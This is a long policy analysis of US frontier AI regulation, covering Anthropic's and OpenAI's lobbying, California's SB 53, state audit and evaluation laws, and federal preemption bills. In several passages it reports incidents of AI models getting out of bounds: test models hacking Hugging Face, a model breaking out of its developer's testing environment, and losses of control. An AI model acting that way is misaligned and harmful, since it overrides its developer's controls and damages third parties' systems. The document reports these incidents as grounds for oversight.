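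Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), writing that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers and that damaging them would make no sense. He also pointed to SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. His point about customers explains why Anthropic would want more start-ups that buy Claude, but not whether it would want more start-ups that train competing models.

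Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on the podcast *All-In*. According to Kahn, Sacks warned that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would delay models awaiting approval and handicap the US against China. Kahn answered that San Francisco regulates sandwich shops and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He conceded that large chains probably comply more easily, and noted that China already has stricter rules than the US on labelling AI-generated content.

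Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. In his December post, he said he had read public choice theory, a field that grew partly out of work like Stigler's, to see whether the capture argument held up. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply it to AI is mostly nonsense.

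Some of the argument has been about whether Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but thought the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. A sincere company can still ask for rules that hurt its competitors, so sincerity can't settle why Anthropic supports regulation. The specific rules it requests are better evidence, because the race motive and the wish to raise rivals' costs would both lead a company to support regulation but to ask for different rules.

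### Who is exempt

Anthropic has asked for rules that would exempt small competitors, whereas a company trying to crush them should want the law to cover them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, which would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

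A ten-person start-up would almost never meet these thresholds. Eric Miller, a technology adviser, overlooked this when he objected in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that such a company could not comply with complex rules designed for one of Anthropic's size. SB 53 does still require smaller companies that train frontier models to report incidents, so Amodei overstates the exemption when he writes that the law exempts smaller companies completely.

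An exemption in a law is weaker evidence of a company's motives than one the company proposed itself, because legislators have their own reasons to protect small businesses. Stigler found that in an oil import scheme the industry had sought, the government gave the smallest refiners quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%.

Anthropic's thresholds would also cover its large competitors, so it could still be trying to raise OpenAI's or Meta's costs. But the details fit the race argument well. The spending test would cover a rich developer with no revenue, which a revenue threshold alone would miss, and the computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws.

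### Who pays

The June framework would also be expensive for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to block dangerous models and for penalties tied to global annual revenue. If the penalty were 1%, a company with $65 billion in revenue would pay $650 million.

Hviid and Olczak warn regulators that a company may support a rule that seems to be against its interests because it expects the rule to reduce the number of its competitors. That is a real danger when a rival is close to leaving the market. It is a poor explanation of support for rules that mainly cover companies like Google and Meta, which will not give up AI over the price of an audit. The idea that strict safety rules are a form of capture by the largest companies is also hard to reconcile with SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

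However, a proposal places no burden on a company until somebody enacts it, and the blocking power in Anthropic's October draft was narrower than critics wanted. In his December post, Amodei defends the use of courts. He argues that an agency with unlimited power to block models often becomes lax because nobody makes it follow a disciplined procedure, and that an agency that must justify its decisions tends to be more rigorous. He gives no example, and he admits that his position looks self-interested and that Anthropic has its biases. A legislature could also require an agency to explain its decisions without making it go to court first.

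### What happens to open models

The evidence on *open-weight models* is the hardest to interpret. Their developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify the models, which are a substitute for the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American ones. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights amid talk of restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

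Amodei responded that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) quotes him calling less capable open models "a public good". Anthropic instead asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter control of chips going to authoritarian governments, and action against companies that train models on others' outputs on an industrial scale.

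The same safety test can be much harder for an open model to pass than for a closed one. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Amodei has argued that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access or update safeguards. If a test requires safeguards to withstand determined attempts to remove them, a closed model might pass while an equally capable open one fails. A rule that applies this test to both could then keep the strongest open models off the market.

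Worry about catastrophe and worry about profits would each lead Anthropic to support a rule that could stop the release of powerful open models, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released and customers can run a good one without paying Anthropic. The two motives predict different positions on weaker open models, which can take plenty of business from Claude without posing much danger. A company protecting its profits should want expensive tests for those too. Amodei says he wants lighter tests for models behind the frontier, which is some evidence that he is not just protecting profits, though where the law draws the line between frontier and weaker models matters more than the principle.

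Anthropic's other two requests better fit the theory of raising rivals' costs. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train models, and action against copying would too. Both may be justified on security grounds, and Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. But a company that wanted only to weaken its foreign competitors would ask for the same things.

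### OpenAI, Meta and the investors

OpenAI's record is better explained by a wish for cheap, predictable rules than by a plan to burden rivals. Lehane's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for other ways to comply and warned against driving start-ups out of California. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* quotes Brundage calling the letter "filled with misleading garbage". After SB 53 became law, persuading other states to copy it required little of OpenAI and spared it from having to meet several different standards.

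OpenAI's support for audits is harder to explain this way, because audits were a new expense. It may have accepted them in exchange for uniform rules, or because it wanted competitors audited too. On open weights, OpenAI first joined Anthropic in calling for more scrutiny. It then signed the letter defending them after other companies had done so, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since the letter opposed broad limits rather than all testing, but signing it also spared OpenAI the criticism that Anthropic got.

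Meta is in B's position in the two-company example. A rule that makes developers answer for what others do with their models burdens Meta more than it burdens a company that keeps its weights private, because Meta can't supervise people who have downloaded Llama. Meta opposed SB 1047, as one would expect from its commercial interests, whatever its managers believe about openness. Nvidia benefits from open models in a different way, because everyone who runs one needs chips. Stigler observed that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Open models compete with Anthropic's products as margarine competes with butter, but they increase demand for Nvidia's chips as bread increases demand for butter.

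The venture investors say they are concerned about start-ups. A fund that worried only about small companies' compliance costs should have become much friendlier to AI bills once they exempted those companies from most duties. But Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund, kept fighting state AI rules after California adopted its $500 million threshold. Andreessen Horowitz may expect some of its companies to grow past the threshold, or to lose the open models they build on. It may also believe that regulation tends to expand. Gavin Baker, the investor whose comments on *All-In* prompted Amodei's August post, worried more broadly that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry.

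Sacks uses "regulatory capture" only for rules that burden a company's rivals. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, uses it for any process that makes public bodies serve corporations rather than people. In 100 articles about AI policy, it found 249 cases that matched its patterns. By that definition, investors who persuade a legislature to pass no rules may have captured it as thoroughly as a developer that writes its own rules.

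## Whether a compromise law leads to stronger ones

Amodei has called SB 53 only a beginning. In his December 2026 post, which 凤凰网 translated, he goes further, writing that the law's passage allowed Anthropic to advance stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. If that is right, the public lost less from Wiener's concessions than it seemed to in September 2025, because other legislators could win back what he gave up.

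A weak law could also make stronger ones less likely. Companies that have adapted to it can defend it as the limit, telling the next legislature that rules already exist and that anything stricter would only cause confusion.

If SB 53 was a stepping stone, later bills would reuse its text and add duties, and companies that accepted SB 53 would accept some of the additions. If it became a limit, companies would cite it against stricter bills, and legislators would cut those bills back until they resembled it. New York is the clearest example of a limit, since its legislature passed a stricter bill before SB 53 became law and Governor Hochul then replaced it with California's wording. The evidence from Illinois, Massachusetts and California is more mixed.

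### Illinois enacts the audits that California dropped

Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 substantially on the two earlier laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so they probably adopted some of SB 53's concessions.

The main addition is a yearly audit, starting on 1 January 2028, that measures each company against its own safety commitments (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

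Ten months after California's legislators cut an audit requirement from SB 53, Illinois enacted one that starts two years earlier than California's would have. This may help Californians too, because if a developer writes one framework to satisfy all three states, the Illinois auditor will also check the developer's promises to California.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill by its committee hearing in May. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes a "fierce tech lobby" against the bill that did not include those two companies. The House passed it anyway. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that AI safety experts said it would be the nation's leading check on the power of big AI companies. Governor Pritzker could have sent the bill back with changes, but he had already said he would sign it, and he did so on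 6 July.

Amodei writes that Anthropic played a key role in getting the law passed. He doesn't explain what that involved, so the company may have asked for the audits, or it may have backed them only once they were in the text.

What happened in Illinois fits the idea that SB 53 was a step toward stronger laws. Legislators there borrowed its text and added an audit requirement, which two large companies accepted. But the requirement was fairly mild, because each company chooses the promises that its auditor checks.

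### Massachusetts and the evaluations every four months

The Massachusetts Senate tried to go further. Just after midnight on 24 July 2026, it passed a $575.4 million economic development package that included AI rules, as the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported. A last-minute amendment from Senator Rush, dated 23 July and published as Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), had made those rules stricter by adding public risk reports, a yearly audit and an independent evaluation. In California and New York, by contrast, late changes had mostly weakened the bills.

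| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider checks | Whether the developer followed its framework and the law's disclosure rules | Much the same | How dangerous the models are, and whether the developer's own risk report is sound |
| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Earliest start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

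The evaluation is the part that no US state has required before. The developer first publishes a report on the catastrophic risks of its models, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion, and updates it at least every 180 days. It then hires an evaluator, who gets the unredacted documents, access to the most capable models, and the right to ask questions. The evaluator makes a separate assessment of each risk, including how far the models could automate AI research. It must state any disagreement with the developer's report and publish its findings within 30 days of delivering them.

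The two schedules aren't quite aligned. Suppose a developer publishes a risk report on 1 January and completes an evaluation on 31 January. The next evaluation is due by 31 May, but the next risk report isn't due until 30 June. The second evaluator would have to review a five-month-old report, but could still test the current models.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Safety groups also support its AI rules (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). Google and OpenAI oppose its evaluations.

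Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy team, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. This comparison helps the case for the Massachusetts evaluations more than Fowler may have intended, because an inspector who checks only brake lights and wipers will pass a car whose engine is about to catch fire.

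OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worry legislators. The amendment does not require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Any delay would have to come from the work itself, such as the time staff spend answering an evaluator's questions. That is a real burden, but much smaller than the burden of an approval system.

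Google's objection is better. Google argues that nobody has yet agreed on standards for such tests, which makes both the results and compliance uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. The amendment only partly answers this. It requires the attorney general to publish standards within a year for who may act as an evaluator, but not for the tests. The first evaluations could be due before those standards exist. But standards for the tests may never develop if nobody has to run them.

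On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to the committee negotiating the bill and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, arguing that Massachusetts should copy Illinois instead. Three weeks later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. That may well be true of the yearly audit, but the sentence leaves out that the company was opposing the evaluations in the same bill.

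OpenAI's position fits the idea of a limit that companies defend, but the limit has moved from California's law, which doesn't require audits, to the Illinois law. OpenAI's support for audits partly bears out Lehane's statement in his September article that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". However, OpenAI does not extend that support to the next state that wants to go further.

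The Massachusetts proposal may still fail. The House passed its version of the package by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, without any rules on frontier AI, and six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two chambers' versions since 30 July. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), they had not reached a deal by early December, and the bill dies unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January 2027. Finegold is one of the six, which helps the proposal, but the House has never voted for the evaluation requirement and Governor Maura Healey left AI safeguards out of her own proposal. If the final bill leaves out the requirement, it will be hard to tell whether OpenAI and Google persuaded the negotiators to drop it or the House didn't want it.

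### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

Two days after its second Massachusetts letter, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* had warned that California might create a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 environmental law that made housing much harder to build. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the new request "a surprising 180".

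The change followed a July incident in which models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, lists two requests:

- Developers should have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
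- Developers should have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that the model can't get around the company's internal controls.

Lehane later described a third, which would require a developer to notify the victim promptly in writing when a model breaks into another organisation's systems during development or testing and reads, changes or destroys protected material.

These requests address a gap, but they are narrow. The monitoring request covers roughly the kind of incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI. In September 2025, Wiener had cut the duty to report stolen model weights before anyone gets hurt, and none of the three requests would restore it. OpenAI also didn't ask for audits or wider whistleblower protection. Telling the victim about a hack doesn't inform the state, which might notice a pattern across companies that no single victim could see.

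Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, SB 53. Anthropic had already named three improvements when it endorsed the bill in 2025, though the bill had not yet become law.

OpenAI also asked very late, publishing its request on 21 August when the legislative session ended on 31 August. Because of the 72-hour rule, legislators had about a week to draft an amendment and find a bill to put it in, and they didn't make the change. The timing fits a company that wanted credit for a proposal that was unlikely to pass, but it also fits one that had spent the previous three weeks dealing with a serious security failure.

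The legislature did pass two bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405, and Newsom signed both on 9 September. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, so StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) overstates what they do when it describes them as "new audit requirements". SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and a developer that uses one can mention it in court if later sued over harm. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a public register from 2029.

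OpenAI formally endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them, when the text was already final. Lehane said the company had not previously endorsed some of the bills on its list and had changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

### Amodei's claim about five states

Amodei doesn't say the bills in the five states passed, and most haven't. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier AI laws. It did not list Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana or Massachusetts.

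Amodei also doesn't name the bills, describe their clauses or explain how SB 53 influenced them. Republicans control the legislatures in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, and they are not known for modeling their laws on California's. SB 53 may still have helped there. A legislator could answer a common objection by pointing out that California had regulated frontier developers and they had not left. But Amodei offers no evidence that this argument persuaded any legislator, and the same states might have considered similar bills even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53.

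Massachusetts is the only one of the five whose history allows a proper test of his claim, and it counts against the strong version. Finegold filed *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* in the Massachusetts Senate on 17 January 2025, eight months before SB 53 became law. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, its framework includes yearly safety assessments, outside audits and incident reports to the attorney general. So Finegold did not need SB 53 to give him the idea. His bill looks more like SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a few months earlier, and this suggests that failed bills can also inspire later ones.

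SB 53 influenced the text that the Senate passed in 2026. The evaluations cover risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, nearly the same thresholds as California's. The amendment also defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which is how Wiener narrowed SB 53's whistleblower clause after companies complained about leaks. The strictest state proposal in the country, backed by Anthropic, therefore contains a concession that California legislators made to other companies.

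The effect of a compromise law seems to depend on what the next state would have done without it. If a state has no rules or plans, a finished text saves years of drafting and gives legislators something to add to. But a state that was about to pass a stricter law, as New York was, can end up with a weaker one.

### Incidents and public alarm

Public alarm about AI is another explanation for the stricter bills of 2026. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes the lawyer Goli Mahdavi, who thinks public trust in AI may be at an all-time low and calls the scale of the Hugging Face incident shocking. If alarm caused the change, legislators might have passed stronger rules even without SB 53.

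The order of events helps to separate the explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Finegold files his first bill |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, without audits |
| May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic back audits in Illinois |
| June 2026 | Two Californian legislators promote a pair of bills on outside AI assessments |
| 6 July 2026 | Pritzker signs SB 315 |
| 24 July 2026 | Massachusetts Senate passes the evaluations |
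| Late July 2026 | Hugging Face incident |
| 21 August 2026 | OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53 |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 7 December 2026 | Californian legislators introduce AB 1 and SB 27 |

The incident can't explain Illinois's law, which the state had already enacted. It probably can't explain the Massachusetts vote either, because the senators had little or no time to react. California's two auditing bills were also well under way by then, as *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reported on 18 June.

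General worry about AI could still have influenced all of these. Both companies cite AI progress to explain their own changes of position. Lehane points to the jump in capabilities. Amodei writes that by mid-2026 AI progress and a changed political climate had made it possible to move from transparency laws to audits and tests that could block a release. This explanation is in some tension with the credit he gives SB 53 a few sentences earlier, though a law and a change in mood can both help.

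The incident clearly mattered from August onward. Newsom mentioned "recent incidents" when he signed the auditing bills, and on 18 September he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses. A year earlier, Wiener had cut back SB 53 to try to get Newsom's signature.

SB 53 and the incident both contributed to AB 1, the ASSURE Act. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that the public knows about recent losses of control mostly because companies chose to disclose them. The bill would cover such incidents and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at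 imminent risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large developers, which the bill defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research, instead of defining them by revenue. Newsweek reports that California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a court for such orders.

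SB 27, introduced the same day by State Senator Josh Becker, goes further still. It would require developers to report monthly how they divide their computing power among research, safety and serving customers, and it would let the state limit how much they devote to frontier research.

Bauer-Kahan presents AB 1 as a way to strengthen SB 53, and the bill would give new powers to the office that already receives SB 53's incident reports. SB 53 also gave her a good argument, because a major incident happened while the law was in force and fell outside its reporting rules or close to their edge. The concessions of 2025 may therefore help a stronger bill in 2027, by making the first law fail in public. But if Wiener had been able to keep a broad definition of a critical safety incident, California might have had a useful law during the summer of 2026 and less need for a new one.

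AB 1 will also test whether the companies accept a law that goes further than earlier compromises. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will support internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, and embedded evaluators with access similar to employees', all of which overlap with the bill. If companies argue that SB 53 is enough, or that California should stop where Illinois did, they will again be using an earlier compromise to limit new laws.

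Even if SB 53 leads to a stronger law, the delay could matter a lot. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to speed them up. If the legislature passes AB 1 in 2027 without such a vote, the law will take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 and in the same month as the first Illinois audit duties. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, which co-sponsors AB 1, told his followers that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, could begin in 2027.

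## Federal bills and the trade for overriding state law

Congress could override most of these state laws, and stop AB 1 from ever taking full effect, by passing a federal law. AI companies would concede a lot to get one. A frontier developer already must follow three state laws, a fourth may pass in Massachusetts within weeks, and no one knows what the fifth will require. A federal ceiling would replace them with a single set of rules.

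Federal preemption would take away states' power to write stricter rules. Safety advocates have won far more in state capitals than in Washington, so they ask what federal standard they would get in return. Preemption also helps win votes in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that some members are very reluctant to pass an AI law that puts no limits on regulation.

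A federal law that is stricter than today's state laws can still be a bad trade, because states can strengthen their laws over time. Suppose a federal law would give the public 8 points of protection a year. State laws give 5 points this year, and the states raise that by 2 points each year.

| Arrangement | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws only | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 45 |
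| Permanent federal ceiling that never changes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Permanent federal ceiling that officials improve by 1 point a year | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 50 |
| Federal ceiling that expires after three years | 8 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 48 |
| Federal floor | 8 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 49 |

The fixed, permanent ceiling starts well ahead of the state laws but gives the public the least over five years. Adding either an expiry date or a power to update the rules would reverse that. The example assumes that states keep improving their laws, and New York's experience with the RAISE Act is a reason to doubt it. If state laws stayed at 5 points, they would total 25, and every federal option would total more.

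### The attempts of 2025

The 2025 proposals offered advocates almost nothing. In May, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have frozen state AI laws for ten years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the freeze as overriding every state law aimed specifically at AI and putting "essentially nothing" in their place. Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay on 5 June and asked Congress for federal transparency rules instead (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the freeze.

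Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach an override to the annual defence bill, and failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

Representative Jay Obernolte had supported the freeze. According to Bullock, he then spent months looking for a Democrat who would put their name to a bill that would override state law. Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had persuaded her.

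### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of 4 June, the 269-page Great American AI Act, was a compromise. Obernolte accepted federal rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation in exchange for Trahan accepting a three-year override of any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

*The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* called the bill the best-drafted federal AI legislation to date. A safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats' AI commission said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

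Bullock, who works at the legal think tank LawAI, agreed that the draft had the best federal safety rules proposed so far, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good. Courts tend to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. California once banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down because in effect it regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots for children might count as a rule about development if companies could comply only by training their models differently. Bullock was more worried that the override would block laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

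He said he would accept Congress overriding state rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports if it also set strong federal rules on the same subjects.

The sponsors moved a long way towards this. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists six backers, three from each party. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the new bill covers one part of the June draft. The override in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) now applies only to state rules for developers on Bullock's three subjects, and it exempts laws that protect children. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower override would be permanent.

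### What the public would get

The bill sets three tiers of duties for developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. A developer that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years needs a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also have an outside evaluator judge its whole approach to catastrophic risk at least every six months.

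The Illinois audit checks whether a developer kept its own promises, while the FRONTIER evaluator has to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The bill defines precautions as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use that definition to justify a good deal of catastrophic risk.

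Evaluators would need a licence from the Commerce Department, which would have to find that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. Commerce would revoke the licence if models that an evaluator had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the developer had ignored the evaluator's warning about the problem. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that evaluators could compete and improve their methods without waiting for Congress. However, the bill also protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so it has to rely mainly on the threat of losing the licence to make them evaluate models carefully.

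One clause reverses the most damaging concession in California's SB 53. The bill counts any theft of model weights or loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anybody gets hurt. The developer in the earlier example, which discovers on 5 March that thieves have copied its model, would have to tell Commerce by 8 March. Under all three state laws, it could wait until the stolen model had injured somebody. At the bill's introduction, Representative Erin Houchin, one of its backers, referred to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

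The fines could also be larger. The maximum is $1 million per violation, as in California, but every day counts as a new violation, so a report that arrives a month late could cost about $30 million.

The bill has gaps too. Commerce may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though cheaper training is a reason to lower it. The two higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a well-funded developer with no product to sell would not need a safety framework. The bill sets no fine for rejecting an evaluator's advice, though Commerce could write rules on when a developer must act on it.

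States would lose some of their most ambitious proposals, including Massachusetts's evaluations every 120 days and the embedded evaluators and 24-hour reports in California's AB 1. In exchange, a state's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. The emergency orders in AB 1 might survive, because suspending a model is not one of the three subjects the override covers.

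OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would prefer one national standard to many state laws. Cimino says common federal standards make sense for incident reports and public disclosure of testing. A company can hold either view and still dislike the bill's licences and emergency powers.

LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. By then the Senate had a rival text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. If the FRONTIER Act lapses in January, the new Democratic committee chairs may have less need to offer an override to win committee votes, but President Trump can veto whatever they pass, so preemption will probably still have some value in negotiations.

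### The draft that Anthropic circulated

While the FRONTIER Act was in committee, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices its own bill. Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

The draft's main provision sets a test for when the government could block a model's release or use. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control.

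Even then, Commerce could not act without petitioning a federal court and making a detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. In most disputes with an agency, by contrast, a court asks whether the agency acted reasonably.

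Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order to stop a model before any dispute over the order was resolved. It would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. For a final order, the Secretary would have to give the facts and reasons in writing. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The penalty for violating an order could be $10 million a day, and anyone who violated one wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

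The table compares the two texts using the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives and what Hashim and Stanciuc reported about the draft.

| Clause | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Which is stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to | FRONTIER |
| Scale of danger required | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same | Neither |
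| What the court does | Reviews a final order, and cancels it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides the whole case afresh | FRONTIER |
| Other federal officials | Cannot block a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe | Cannot suspend a model | Neither, or FRONTIER if the draft's bar is broader |
| Evaluators | Need a licence, which Commerce can revoke | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | FRONTIER |
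| Warning from an evaluator about imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Neither |
| State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden | Neither |
| State power to suspend a dangerous model | Not among the overridden subjects | Overridden | FRONTIER |
| Updating the rules | Commerce sets minimum standards for frameworks and evaluations | Commerce can set no standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe | FRONTIER |
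| Security inside the company | The framework must explain how the developer protects its weights | Fuller rules on security protocols | Anthropic's draft |
| Escaped models and automated AI research | Developers report a loss of control; no rules specific to automated research | Ways of handling both risks | Anthropic's draft |

The last two rows cover serious dangers. A model that speeds up AI research inside a company may never reach the public, so a law about releases might not cover it. Hashim gave the draft credit for both rows but still thought its steps backward were much larger.

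Both bills limit the power of other federal officials to restrict a model (see the row on those officials), though critics mostly blamed Anthropic for this. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, while Cimino says the draft leaves the government's other national security powers and export controls in place. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the bar has exceptions.

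### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it available.

Suppose blocking a model for a few weeks would cost its developer and users $2 billion, and there is a 5% chance the model would otherwise contribute to an attack costing $100 billion. The expected cost of leaving it alone is $5 billion, so the government should block it. A judge who had to consider the $2 billion but could treat the 5% chance as speculation might well refuse to block it.

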